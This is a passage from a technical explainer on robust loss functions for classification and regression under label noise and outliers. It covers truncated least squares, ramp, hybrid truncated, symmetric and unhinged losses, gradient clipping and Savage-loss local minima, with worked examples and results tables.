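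For the six numbers 0, ±0.1, ±0.2 and 10, plain least squares estimates the centre as the mean, 1.67. The five small numbers then have errors between 1.47 and 1.87, within the threshold τ = 2, while 10 has an error of 8.33. Reweighting drops the 10, and the next estimate is 0. The concave-convex procedure approaches 0 more slowly. At each step it replaces the 10 with the current estimate, so the next mean is 1.67/6, or 0.28, followed by 0.05 and 0.008.

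With τ = 1, all six errors are beyond the threshold, so reweighting has no data left to fit. The concave-convex procedure replaces every number with 1.67 and gets a mean of 1.67 again, so it stalls. An estimate of 0 would reduce the total loss from 3 to 0.55, but the loss is flat around 1.67, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move. Starting from the median, 0.05, would have solved the problem immediately.

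With a larger τ, the same problem occurs once the outlier is far enough away. If the outlier is 14 instead of 10, the mean is 2.33, and every number is beyond the threshold even with τ = 2. Moving the outlier further out shifts the starting point away from the truncated loss's minimum, which stays where it was.

### What truncation does to a classifier

With labels of ±1, the size of the error is |y − f(x)| = |1 − v|, so the ceiling applies to margins below 1 − τ and above 1 + τ. With τ = 1.2, an example contributes no gradient if its margin is below −0.2 or above 2.2. A confidently correct example with a margin of 3 has a loss of 0.72, the same as a badly misclassified one. Squared error's penalty for "too correct" predictions grows without limit, and truncation caps it but doesn't remove it.

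The spam filter example shows how much the reweighting method depends on the first fit. The table gives the results of adding bad messages one at a time to the six good ones, fitting plain least squares, and then applying the reweighting method with τ = 1.2.

| Seventh message | Its error in the first fit | Largest error on the six good messages | First boundary | Final boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
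| 10 links, labelled ordinary | 1.37 | 1.14 | 5.7 links | 3 links |
| 20 links, labelled ordinary | 0.72 | 1.15 | none, all ordinary | none, all ordinary |
| 30 links, labelled spam | 0.39 | 1.01 | 4.2 links | 4.2 links |

In the first row, only the mislabelled message is beyond the threshold, and dropping it restores the boundary to 3 links. The choice of τ leaves little room for error, though, because with τ = 1.4 the method would drop nothing and the boundary would stay at 5.7.

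In the other two rows, the bad message has so much leverage that it pulls the first fit towards itself and ends up with the smallest or nearly the smallest error of the seven, so no threshold can exclude it alone. With 20 links and τ = 1, the method drops the three genuine spam messages and keeps the mislabelled one. The problem is the procedure's least-squares start, not the truncated loss. In all three cases, the filter with its boundary at 3 links has the lowest total truncated loss, 1.15, while the fits in the last two rows have totals of 3.42 and 2.48.

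### Experiments with truncated least squares

The idea was used first for regression. Wang, Ma and Ding (2011), in *Robust least square support vector regression*, capped the squared error, trained with the concave-convex procedure, and reported better predictions than the uncapped method, in less time. Yang, Tan and He (2014), in *A robust least squares support vector machine for regression and classification*, covered classification as well. They tested their method on 14 regression and 10 classification data sets with noisy training data. They found that it reduced the effect of the noise significantly more than the plain, weighted and iteratively reweighted least squares support vector machines did.

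Wang and Zhong published a similar algorithm in the same year. The two differ mainly in how they handle the corners of D at ±τ, where its slope is undefined. Wang and Zhong ignore the problem, while Yang and his co-authors round off the corners. According to Chen and Zhou, both algorithms need the full n-by-n kernel matrix and an inverse of the same size, so an average computer can't handle data sets of more than about 10,000 examples.

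Chen and Zhou avoided this by approximating the kernel matrix from a small number of its columns, so that few examples remain in the final formula. On a small artificial problem with clean training data, every version of the machine classified 91.5 per cent of the test examples correctly. With a few outliers added, the plain version fell to 89.5 per cent and the weighted version to 90 per cent, while both truncated versions stayed at 91.5. Their sparse classifier used only two training examples, with or without the outliers. On benchmark data, they report that their method was at least as accurate as related methods and took less time to train, especially on large data sets.

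Zhou and Zhou extended the approach to many other losses. A loss can be written as a function ψ(u) of u = 1 − v. If Au² − ψ(u) is convex for some finite A, the same split works with Au² as the convex part, and each training round again requires solving a linear system. Any loss whose second derivative has an upper limit M qualifies, with A = M/2. The Savage loss qualifies because its second derivative never exceeds about 0.62.

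They flipped 20 per cent of the training labels in four benchmark data sets and left the test labels unchanged. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The hinge results come from LibSVM, a standard program for support vector machines, and the bounded results cover seven losses.

| Data set | Hinge, 0% and 20% flipped | Squared, 0% and 20% | Best bounded, 0% and 20% | Worst bounded, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
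| Adult | 84.65, 78.25 | 84.56, 84.55 | 85.16, 85.09 | 82.62 |
| Ijcnn | 98.40, 93.80 | 94.65, 93.90 | 98.46, 97.68 | 93.96 |
| Shuttle | 99.81, 98.89 | 98.80, 98.71 | 99.83, 99.81 | 98.81 |
| Vehicle | 84.40, 84.28 | 85.24, 85.19 | 85.49, 85.46 | 84.28 |

Plain squared error does surprisingly well, given that it has the steepest penalty in the table and no ceiling. It loses at most 0.75 points, compared with more than 6 for the hinge loss on Adult. As on Long and Servedio's data, random flips shrink the average score under squared error, here to 0.6 times its clean value, without changing its sign. Individual flips also add some scatter, but it largely cancels out over thousands of examples.

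So random flips are a poor test of whether squared error needs a ceiling. On Ijcnn, the best bounded loss beats squared error by 3.8 points whether or not the labels are flipped, so the advantage has little to do with noise. Squared error instead does badly when a feature is corrupted, or when a bad label lies far from the boundary with no nearby examples to counteract it, as in the spam example.

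Truncation also doesn't help much when there is no contamination. On three regression data sets without added noise, Zhou and Zhou measured root-mean-square test errors of 0.315, 0.454 and 6.868 for truncated least squares, against 0.314, 0.455 and 6.725 for plain least squares. Truncated least squares took about as long to train on the first two data sets and about three times as long on the third (84 seconds instead of 25).

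The speed of these methods is less open to doubt. On Adult with flipped labels, LibSVM took 104 seconds, while the bounded losses took between 0.6 and 1.5 seconds. Part of the difference is due to the approximate kernel matrix, which LibSVM doesn't use.

### The ramp loss

The ramp loss puts a ceiling on the hinge loss instead of on squared error:

φ(v) = min(max(0, 1 − v), a), with a > 0.

The ramp loss has zero gradient on examples with margins below 1 − a or above 1. Above 1 the loss itself is also zero, so it avoids truncated least squares' penalty on confidently correct predictions. Wu and Liu (2007) criticized the ordinary hinge loss in *Robust truncated hinge loss support vector machines* for its sensitivity to outliers and for the large number of training examples that its classifiers have to keep. The ramp loss addresses both problems because examples on either flat part do not appear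 in the classifier's formula.

The ramp loss is also a difference of convex functions, max(0, 1 − v) − max(0, 1 − v − a), so the concave-convex procedure applies. Linearising the second hinge cancels the pull on every example beyond the ceiling. But the convex part is now a hinge loss, so each round has to solve a whole support vector machine, whereas truncated least squares only has to solve a linear system. The split of Zhou and Zhou doesn't avoid this, because it needs Au² minus the hinge to be convex. The slope of the hinge jumps up at u = 0, so the slope of the difference jumps down there, and the difference isn't convex for any A. Zhou and Zhou have to round off the corner first.

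Huang, Shi and Suykens (2014), in *Ramp Loss Linear Programming Support Vector Machine*, attribute the effectiveness of local search on the ramp loss to its piecewise linear form. They replaced the usual squared penalty on the parameters with a sum of absolute values. This made the whole training problem piecewise linear, so they could use linear programming, for which fast and reliable software exists. They also added a strategy for searching beyond the nearest local minimum. In their experiments, the classifier was more robust than hinge-loss machines and used fewer training examples than a ramp-loss classifier with the squared penalty.

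### The hybrid truncated loss

A recent version of this idea comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss*. With s = 1 − v, their loss is

- 0 if s ≤ 0;
- 6s/5 if 0 < s ≤ 2/3;
- (−9s² + 18s − 4)/5 if 2/3 < s < 1;
- 1 if s ≥ 1.

This loss rises in a straight line like the ramp loss, then bends smoothly into its ceiling at s = 1, where the margin is zero. Misclassified examples therefore have no pull. The pull is 1.2 for margins between 1/3 and 1, and it shrinks to zero as the margin falls from 1/3 to 0. Under the Savage loss, the pull is strongest for examples slightly on the wrong side of the boundary.

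Gradient descent would do badly with such a loss because no misclassified example could ever move the classifier. Yang and colleagues instead use the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits the problem in two by giving each example a separate variable qᵢ to stand in for 1 − vᵢ. One step sets each qᵢ separately, balancing the loss at qᵢ against the squared distance from qᵢ to a value zᵢ given by the current classifier. The next step adjusts w and b to fit the new qᵢ, and a further update penalises any remaining mismatch.

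Because the method treats each example separately, it can move qᵢ across the flat part of the loss. Suppose the loss has a weight of 2 in this comparison and zᵢ = 1.5, which corresponds to a misclassified example. Leaving qᵢ at 1.5 adds 2 × 1 = 2 to the objective. Moving it to 0 adds only ½ × 1.5² = 1.125, so the method moves it, and the classifier is then adjusted toward classifying the example correctly. For zᵢ above 2, moving qᵢ to 0 would add more than 2, so the method leaves qᵢ unchanged and treats the example as an outlier.

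The method is fast because only a small working set of examples enters the linear system for w. On one data set of 9,888 examples, the working set fell below 5 per cent of the data within several rounds, and the whole run took about 20 rounds. The paper uses the term "global convergence", but it proves only that if the iterations converge, they converge to a local minimum.

The next table shows averages over ten data sets with 1,605 to 32,561 training examples. The 0-1 version assigns a loss of 1 to every margin below 1 and uses the same kind of solver as the hybrid loss.

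| Loss | Test accuracy | Training examples kept | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 88.72% | 3,475 | 21.7 s |
| Squared | 88.69% | 12,168 | 42.6 s |
| Ramp | 88.43% | 1,463 | 629.3 s |
| 0-1 | 88.80% | 446 | 3.2 s |
| Hybrid truncated | 88.88% | 348 | 2.7 s |

The hybrid loss is only 0.16 points more accurate than the hinge loss and 0.19 points more accurate than squared error. The solver for the ramp loss, the concave-convex procedure, trains a full support vector machine in every round and took more than 200 times as long as the solver for the hybrid loss. The ceiling doesn't explain this difference, because both losses have one.

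Yang and colleagues also flipped up to 10 per cent of the labels in two smaller data sets, and conclude from the hybrid loss's higher accuracy that it is more robust. The results don't really support this. On the data set called australian, accuracy fell from 86.09 to 78.84 per cent with the hybrid loss, from 85.51 to 78.55 with the hinge loss and from 86.09 to 78.64 with squared error. On the breast cancer data, it fell by about 9 points with every method. Such similar drops suggest that the test labels were flipped along with the training labels. With 10 per cent of the test labels flipped, a classifier unaffected by the training noise would score 78.9 per cent on australian with the hybrid loss and 78.4 with the hinge loss. The reported figures are almost exactly the same, which would mean that 10 per cent noise did little harm to any of the methods.

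They also adapted the hybrid loss to images described by two sets of features and compared it with six other methods on 45 pairs of image classes. The hybrid loss had the highest average accuracy, 88.60 per cent. A method based on plain squared error came second with 87.88, ahead of three methods with bounded losses, which scored between 86.17 and 86.27.

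## Boundedness and symmetry: what protects against random label flips

Squared error is unbounded, yet random label flips barely affected its performance in Zhou and Zhou's tests, while the hinge loss dropped more than 6 points on one data set. So properties other than boundedness can also protect a loss from flipped labels. Much depends on the sum φ(v) + φ(−v), which is an example's loss plus its loss with the opposite label.

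### How flips change the average loss

If an example has margin v under its correct label, flipping the label changes the margin to −v. When each label flips with probability ρ, the expected loss is

(1 − ρ)φ(v) + ρφ(−v) = (1 − 2ρ)φ(v) + ρ(φ(v) + φ(−v)).

The first term on the right is the clean loss times a positive constant, so it ranks classifiers as the clean loss does. Only the second term can change that ranking. A loss is symmetric if φ(v) + φ(−v) equals the same constant K for every v. The second term is then ρK for every classifier, so noisy and clean data have the same minimiser.

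Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, call a loss noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels gives a classifier with the same accuracy on clean data as training on clean labels. They proved that any symmetric loss is noise-tolerant at any flip rate below one half. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^v) and the ramp loss are symmetric, but none of the standard convex losses are.

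| Loss | Range of φ(v) + φ(−v) | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 (ignoring scores of exactly zero) | 1 | yes |
| Sigmoid | 1 | yes |
| Ramp with ceiling 2 | 2 | yes |
| Ramp with ceiling 1 | 1 to 2 | no |
| Savage | 0.5 to 1 | no |
| Truncated least squares, τ = 1.2 | 0.72 to 1.44 | no |
| Tangent | 2 to 21.7 | no |
| Hinge | 2 upwards, no limit | no |
| Logistic | 1.39 upwards, no limit | no |
| Squared | 2 upwards, no limit | no |

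The ramp loss is symmetric only if its sloping part is centered at zero. With a ceiling of 2, the slope runs from v = −1 to v = 1, and the losses at v and −v always add up to 2. With a ceiling of 1, the slope runs only from v = 0 to v = 1, so the sum changes with v and the loss is no longer symmetric.

A loss doesn't have to be symmetric to tolerate symmetric label noise. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, proved that squared error, which isn't symmetric, tolerates this noise when the classifier is linear, because flipping labels with probability ρ multiplies all the best parameters by 1 − 2ρ. Symmetry is necessary under the stricter requirement in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) that noise preserve the ranking of all classifiers, including those that pick their scores at random, and not just which one is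 best.

This assumes that every example has the same flip rate. If the rate is ρ(x), a symmetric loss weights each example by 1 − 2ρ(x), so examples in noisy regions count for less. A classifier with zero loss everywhere remains the best, but if every available classifier makes errors, the new weights can change which one has the lowest expected loss. Manwani and Sastry give an example with the 0-1 loss. One linear classifier makes two errors and another makes four, with one error in common. The first classifier's other error is on a point with a flip rate of 0.125, which has weight 0.75. The second classifier's other three errors are on points with a flip rate of 0.4, which have a total weight of 0.6, so the second classifier has the lower expected loss on noisy data.

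For noise that varies with x, Ghosh and colleagues need clean data that some classifier fits perfectly. Because the sigmoid loss is never exactly zero, they also need a sigmoid steep enough to make that classifier's loss negligible.

### Every loss has a symmetric part

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, show that any loss splits in exactly one way (up to constants) into a symmetric loss and a term that ignores the label. With two classes the split is

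φ(v) = ½(φ(v) − φ(−v)) + ½(φ(v) + φ(−v)).

Random flips multiply the first part by 1 − 2ρ and leave the second unchanged. As noise increases, the part that depends on the labels shrinks, so the label-independent part has more influence.

For the Savage loss, (1 − tanh v)²/4, the split gives −½ tanh v and ¼(1 + tanh² v). The first part is the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^(2v)) minus one half. The second part is a bounded penalty on confident scores, smallest at v = 0 and growing with |v|. The logistic loss splits into −v/2 and a penalty that grows without limit, roughly as |v|/2.

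This is why noise pulls Savage scores towards zero. For an example whose label is certain, the best score on clean data is infinite. It falls to 1.10 with 10 per cent noise, 0.69 with 20 per cent and 0.20 with 40 per cent. The sign never changes, so a model that can choose each score separately still classifies correctly. A linear model has to compromise between examples, so the penalty can change its decisions.

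### How much harm flips can do to the Savage loss

Let R(f) be the average clean loss of a classifier f, and let S(f) be the average of φ(v) + φ(−v) over the same examples. The expected noisy loss is (1 − 2ρ)R(f) + ρS(f). Let g be the classifier that minimises it. Since g does at least as well on noisy data as any other classifier f,

(1 − 2ρ)(R(g) − R(f)) ≤ ρ(S(f) − S(g)).

For the Savage loss, S always lies between ½ and 1, so the right side is at most ρ/2. Taking f to be the best classifier on clean data gives

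R(g) − R(f) ≤ ρ/(2(1 − 2ρ)).

With 10 per cent noise, training on the noisy labels therefore raises the clean loss by at most 0.0625. The limit is 0.17 at 20 per cent and 0.375 at 30 per cent. At 40 per cent it is 1, which is uninformative because the Savage loss never exceeds 1. In practice the bound stops being useful sooner, since a classifier that scores every example zero already has a loss of only 0.25.

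The same steps work for any bounded loss if the ½ is replaced by the width of the range in the table. A symmetric loss has a width of zero, so its bound is zero. The Tangent loss has a width of 19.7, which gives a bound of 2.5 at 10 per cent noise.

The argument fails for the logistic loss because φ(v) + φ(−v) is always at least |v|. A classifier with large, correct scores has almost no clean loss, but its S(f) can be arbitrarily large. On Long and Servedio's three-point data, the perfect classifier with w₁ = 220 has a clean loss of about 0.08, and the second term adds 5.7 at 10 per cent noise. Comparing the noisy minimiser with a classifier that always scores zero still limits the minimiser's clean loss to 0.77, but this bound is not useful because scoring zero everywhere already gives a loss of 0.69.

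#### From loss to errors

A bound on the loss is less useful than a bound on the number of mistakes. For the Savage loss we can get one if some linear classifier fits the clean data perfectly and nothing limits the size of the weights. Let q be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label. With flips at rate ρ, the expected loss on that example is

(q − (1 − ρ))² + ρ(1 − ρ).

Scaling up the perfect classifier's weights brings q close to 1 on every example, which makes the squared term ρ². The noisy minimiser must do at least as well, so its squared terms average at most ρ². Every example that it misclassifies has q ≤ ½ and a squared term of at least (½ − ρ)². The fraction of mistakes is therefore at most

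ρ²/(½ − ρ)².

This bound is 6.25 per cent at 10 per cent noise and 44 per cent at 20 per cent, and from 25 per cent noise onwards it excludes nothing. The guarantee holds for every data set that a linear classifier can separate, however small the margins. Long and Servedio's theorem shows that no loss in their convex class can have such a guarantee. A fading pull therefore does protect against random label flips here, provided that training finds the global minimum.

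### Where the Savage loss fails

On the three-point data, 6.25 per cent of four examples is less than one, so at 10 per cent noise the Savage loss classifies all four correctly. With γ = 0.01, the two candidates are again a perfect classifier with a large w₁ and one with a small w₁ that misclassifies both penalizers. The table gives the lowest noisy loss for each kind of classifier.

| Labels flipped | Large w₁, no errors | Small w₁, two errors |
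|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.093 | 0.195 |
| 20% | 0.170 | 0.219 |
| 30% | 0.233 | 0.236 |
| 40% | 0.280 | 0.247 |

The order reverses at about 31 per cent noise. At 40 per cent, the minimiser is roughly w₁ = 0.21 and w₂ = 2.2, and it misclassifies half of the clean examples. Noise has lowered the ideal score to 0.20, and the large-margin example's excessive confidence now adds more loss than the other three examples' closeness to the boundary. On these data, the Savage loss is therefore robust to light noise but not to heavy noise, while the logistic loss fails at 1.2 per cent.

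Van Rooyen and colleagues had conjectured that strictly proper losses whose scores cover all real numbers are never fully robust with linear classifiers, whether or not the losses are convex. The Savage loss meets those conditions, and the bottom row of the table supports the conjecture for this loss.

Their own evidence is weaker. They tested two non-convex losses, the Tangent loss and the t-logistic loss, on the three-point data with γ = 1/60 and 30 per cent noise, searching a fine grid of weights and then running a local optimiser from 100 random starts. With both losses, the resulting classifier got half of the examples wrong. But the Tangent loss fails even with clean labels, because it penalises the large-margin example for scoring too high. Its best linear classifier gets both penalizers wrong, with an average loss of 0.65, against at least 0.69 for any classifier that makes no errors.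 The failure of the t-logistic loss, log(1 − v + √(1 + v²)), is genuine, but that loss is unbounded even though its gradient fades, so the result doesn't show that bounded losses fail.

### Strictly proper losses can't be strictly robust

*Composite Binary Losses* defines robustness in terms of forecasts instead of decisions. A loss is robust at a true probability η if some forecast is optimal both with and without noise. The 0-1 loss is always robust in this sense, since any forecast on the correct side of one half is optimal and label flips never move a probability across one half.

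Random label flips can change decisions at thresholds other than 0.5. Suppose a spam filter deletes a message only if the probability of spam is at least 0.8. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped, a true probability of 0.85 becomes 0.78, and the filter keeps a message that it should delete. The same happens to every message with a true probability between 0.8 and 0.875.

Every proper loss is a weighted mixture of losses with a single threshold like this one. A strictly proper loss puts weight on thresholds throughout the range from 0 to 1, so any shift in the probability caused by noise crosses thresholds with positive weight. More directly, its unique best forecast is η on clean data and η̃ = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ on noisy data, and these are equal only when η = 1/2. The Savage loss weights all thresholds equally, so it fails this test, as the logistic loss does.

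How much this matters depends on the purpose. The definition is strict, since a forecast that drops from 1 to 0.9 counts as a failure even though the decision is unchanged. It also lets the model choose each forecast freely, so it doesn't distinguish the Savage loss from the logistic loss on the three-point data. Someone who knows ρ can recover the true probability as (η̃ − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ). The sigmoid loss doesn't allow this, because its best scores are infinite. A loss can't be both symmetric and strictly proper, so one that is completely immune to flips can't also give the probabilities.

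### The unhinged loss

Can a convex loss be symmetric? Rewrite the condition as φ(v) = K − φ(−v). If φ is convex, the left side is convex and the right side is concave, and only a straight line is both. So van Rooyen and colleagues proposed a straight line,

φ(v) = 1 − v,

and called it the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss without the corner. Here φ(v) + φ(−v) is always 2, so symmetric noise has no effect on the minimiser. Apart from rescaling and adding constants, no other convex loss has this property.

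The unhinged loss rises without limit on wrong predictions, as every useful convex loss must. Long and Servedio's theorem covers losses that level off at zero on correct predictions, so it does not apply to the unhinged loss, which keeps falling without limit. A flipped copy of a confidently classified example still brings a large penalty, but each unflipped copy brings a reward of the same size, and below 50 per cent noise there are more unflipped copies. Lemire Paquin and colleagues contrast this with the sigmoid and ramp losses, which achieve robustness by reducing the influence of misclassified examples, whereas the unhinged loss maintains the influence of correctly classified ones.

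The claim that no convex loss is robust to label noise, which *What killed the Convex Booster ?* found in the literature, is therefore false. It also fails in a second way if the noise rate is known. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe a correction from earlier work by Natarajan and colleagues, which replaces φ with

((1 − ρ)φ(v) − ρφ(−v))/(1 − 2ρ).

The expected value of this loss on noisy data equals the expected value of φ on clean data. When φ is the logistic loss, this loss is log(1 + e^(−v)) − ρv/(1 − 2ρ), which is still convex. Like the unhinged loss, it falls below zero for large margins. That is a danger with small samples, because a model flexible enough to fit the wrong labels can lower it without limit.

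#### What unhinged training does

A straight-line loss has no lowest point, so the size of the weights has to be limited. The best weight vector then points in the direction of the average of y·x, and training needs no iterations. The classifier compares an input with the average member of each class. Randomly flipping labels at rate ρ multiplies the expected average by 1 − 2ρ, which changes its length but not its direction.

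Strong regularisation makes other convex losses behave like the unhinged loss. If a support vector machine's penalty on the weights is large enough to keep every margin below 1, no example reaches the corner of the hinge, and the solution is identical to the unhinged one. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, as the squared penalty on the weights grows, the direction of the weights approaches the unhinged direction for any twice-differentiable loss in Long and Servedio's class. The penalty shrinks the margins v towards 0, where all these losses are nearly linear.

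Their experiment on Long and Servedio's data used 800 training examples and averaged the results over 125 runs. The unhinged classifier made no errors with up to 40 per cent of the labels flipped. The classifier trained with the hinge loss had an average error of 15 per cent with 10 per cent of the labels flipped and 42 per cent with 40 per cent flipped.

Immunity to random flips does not protect against outliers. If we measure the number of links from 3 in the spam example, the six correctly labelled messages have features −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The sum of y·x is 12 and the boundary is at 3 links. Adding the misfiled spam with 10 links reduces the sum to 5 and moves the boundary only to 3.2. But a misfiled message with 20 links would make the sum −5, and the filter would then misclassify all six correctly labelled messages. The robustness theorem concerns the average over many random flips,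 so it does not cover a single message far from the rest.

### Robust and wrong

Noise tolerance only requires equal accuracy with and without noise, and two equally bad classifiers satisfy that. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio built a case in which both are as bad as guessing. All the examples have the label +1:

- a quarter are at (1, 0);
- a quarter are at (γ, √(1 − γ²));
- half are at (γ, −2γ), where γ is positive and below about 0.09.

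The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly. With γ = 0.05, the average of y·x is (0.288, 0.200), and the third group's score in that direction is −0.006. The unhinged classifier therefore misclassifies half of the data even with no flipped labels.

The unhinged loss depends only on the average margin. For weights of length 1, the average margin is 0.35 in the unhinged direction and 0.29 for the perfect classifier. Raising a margin that is already safe lowers the loss as much as correcting a mistake, as in Long and Servedio's earlier counterexample with limited weights. In boosting, the gradient therefore never changes, so the algorithm can pick the same weak classifier in every round. The exponential loss avoids this by giving more weight to mistakes, but that weighting also makes it sensitive to flipped labels.

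Real data can show the same pattern in a milder form. On one of the four benchmark data sets in van Rooyen and colleagues' main comparison, the unhinged loss had an error of 19 per cent with clean labels, against 5 per cent for the hinge loss. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the unhinged loss still had an error of 19 per cent, only slightly better than the hinge loss at 21 per cent. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss often gives reasonable accuracy on natural data.

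The sigmoid loss can do better because it flattens out in both directions. On separable data, a perfect classifier with large enough weights brings the loss close to zero, while every misclassified example has a loss of at least one half. The best sigmoid solution is therefore accurate as well as immune to flips, but it needs large scores. If a tight limit on the weights keeps the scores small, the sigmoid loss is nearly the straight line ½ − v/4, and minimising it gives the unhinged classifier and its mistakes. When the scores are large, most examples lie on the flat parts of the curve, where the gradient is close to zero, so the good solution may be hard to reach.

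### Gradient clipping

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) showed in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that gradient clipping does not, in general, help with label noise. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a maximum length τ to that length. Neural-network training often uses it, usually to prevent unstable steps, though it also limits how far any one step can follow a wrong label.

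With a linear score and one example per step, the gradient is φ′(v)·y·x, so limiting its length caps the example's pull, |φ′(v)|. If all inputs have similar lengths, the cap is about the same for every example. Training then minimises a modified loss that equals φ until the pull reaches the cap and is linear beyond that point, like the Huber loss. For the logistic loss with a cap τ below 1, the linear part starts at the margin v where 1/(1 + e^v) = τ.

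The modified loss is still convex and still satisfies the conditions of Long and Servedio's theorem. So for every cap and every noise rate, there is a separable data set on which the linear classifier that minimizes the loss does no better than a coin flip. In the noise identity, the cap only slows the growth of φ(v) + φ(−v) to τ|v|, so a flipped example's influence on training is limited but never vanishes.

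#### Capping the slope in the right place

Menon and colleagues found that moving the cap solves the problem. The pull of the logistic loss is the product of 1/p, the size of the slope of −log p, and p(1 − p), the rate at which the probability p of the observed label changes with the score. Ordinary clipping limits the product. Their version limits only the first factor to τ, for some τ above 1, and leaves the second alone. The resulting loss is

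- −log p if p > 1/τ;
- 1 + log τ − τp if p ≤ 1/τ.

For small p the pull is now τp(1 − p), which approaches zero as the prediction gets worse. With τ = 2, an example at v = −5 has a pull of 0.013, compared with 0.993 under the logistic loss. The loss never exceeds 1 + log τ, which is 1.69 for τ = 2.

By the same identity as above, training on noisy labels raises the clean loss by at most a constant. With τ = 2, φ(v) + φ(−v) stays between 1.39 and 1.69, so 10 per cent label noise raises the clean loss by at most 0.04. As τ approaches 1, the loss becomes the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, and as τ grows, it approaches the logistic loss.

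To test this, Menon and colleagues scattered examples closely around Long and Servedio's points and their mirror images, and flipped 45 per cent of the labels. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Marlen Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, repeated the experiment and couldn't match the published figure at that noise rate. At 20 per cent, their results were nearly the same as the original ones. The partly capped loss always classified perfectly, while the logistic loss and its ordinary capped version did no better than chance. They also found that the original paper had misreported its caps, giving τ = 1 for the ordinary version, which would have left the logistic loss unchanged.

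A second test used 10,000 well-separated examples on a line and 50 outliers about 200 units away on the wrong side. Under both the logistic loss and its capped version, the outliers moved the best weight from infinity to zero, which made the classifier useless. Under the partly capped loss, they had almost no effect.

#### Clipping in a neural network

The theorem concerns linear classifiers. Clipping sometimes helps in neural networks. Mizrahi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after randomly changing a share of the training labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

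| Training loss | 0% changed | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.8 | 84.0 | 67.8 | 44.0 |
| Cross-entropy with clipping | 89.3 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 67.6 |
| Partly capped, τ = 2 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 73.2 |

Clipping added more than 23 points at the highest noise level, whereas the original paper had found a gain of less than 4. The difference may be partly because the network processed 64 images at a time and clipped their average gradient. As Menon and colleagues point out, clipping a batch is not equivalent to any simple change of loss, so neither the theorem nor its remedy describes this case exactly. When the labels were clean, clipping lowered accuracy by 6.5 points here, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same cap lowered it from 75.4 to 23.5 per cent.

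## What non-convex training costs

The guarantees for the Savage loss concern the classifier with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent may not find. It can stop at a local minimum or become very slow, because the flat part of the curve that limits the influence of outliers also shrinks the gradients from clean examples that the model hasn't learned yet.

### Clean examples that look like outliers

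A loss depends only on the margin, so an example with v = −5 has the same pull whether the label or the model is wrong. Suppose a correctly labelled example has a feature vector of length 1 and the gradient step size is 1. Each step then raises the margin by the example's pull. The table shows roughly how many steps the example needs to reach a margin of zero when the model trains on it alone. All three losses use the logistic scale, where the probability of the correct label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) and the Savage loss is (1 − p)².

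| Loss | Pull at v = −5 | Steps from v = −5 | Steps from v = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.993 | 6 | 11 |
| Savage | 0.013 | 83 | 11,000 |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 | 158 | 22,000 |

With the logistic loss, the number of steps grows in proportion to the distance, while with the other two it grows exponentially. (The original Savage loss doubles the score, so it is equally flat at half the margin.) A larger learning rate would reduce the number of steps, but it would also enlarge the steps for every other example.

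The slowdown mainly affects rare but correctly labelled examples that contradict a common pattern for which the model has already learned large scores.

When the data is clean and a linear classifier can separate it, the only problem is slow training. Adding a small multiple of a perfect classifier's weights to the current weights raises every margin. This lowers every example's loss under the Savage loss, or any other loss that always decreases as the margin grows, so no finite weights can be a local minimum. Label noise removes this guarantee because raising the margin of a correctly labelled example lowers the margin of any copy with a flipped label.

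### The Savage loss on the three-point data

Long and Servedio's data show what can then happen. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, the average Savage loss is

0.09 + ¼[(q₁ − 0.9)² + 2(q₂ − 0.9)² + (q₃ − 0.9)²],

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the probabilities of the correct label for the large-margin example, each penalizer and the puller. The global minimum classifies everything correctly. With γ = 0.01 it is close to the weights (110, 0), where the loss is 0.0925.

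Suppose gradient descent starts from zero with steps of size 1. The large-margin example raises w₁ to about 1.1 in roughly 75 steps, then resists any further increase because its probability is already 0.9. Summed over the examples, this resistance peaks at 0.0095, when w₁ is about 1.5, and then fades as the curve flattens. At the peak, the other three examples push w₁ up with a combined force of about 0.0115, slightly more than the resistance, so w₁ slowly passes the peak after about 500 steps.

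Meanwhile w₂ is growing. From about step 600 to step 2,200 it exceeds w₁, and the classifier gets both penalizers wrong. After that w₁ stays larger, and descent moves toward the perfect solution. Someone who stopped after 1,000 steps would have a classifier no better than a coin flip and no sign that more training would fix it.

Halving γ to 0.005 halves the push but leaves the resistance unchanged. The push is then at most 0.006, so w₁ stops at 1.2, before the peak. w₂ climbs to about 16, and descent ends at a true local minimum with a loss of 0.196. From about step 850 on, the classifier misclassifies half of the clean data. The global minimum, near (220, 0), still has a loss of 0.0925 and no errors. Such a local minimum exists whenever γ is below about 0.009.

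On these data, descent from zero with the Savage loss makes the same two mistakes as the logistic loss, even though the Savage loss's global minimum makes none. This contradicts Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos's claim that the Savage loss "does not compromise the computational tractability of classifier design".

The starting point determines the outcome here. With γ = 0.005, descent from (3, 0) reaches the perfect solution because the large-margin example is already on the flat part of its loss curve and contributes little to the gradient. Such a start is easy to find in two dimensions, but with thousands of weights, nobody knows in advance which ones to make large.

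### How many local minima there can be

Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, studied the same kind of problem. Their neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a transfer function, such as the logistic function, to produce an output. The theorem requires that

- the transfer function isn't constant;
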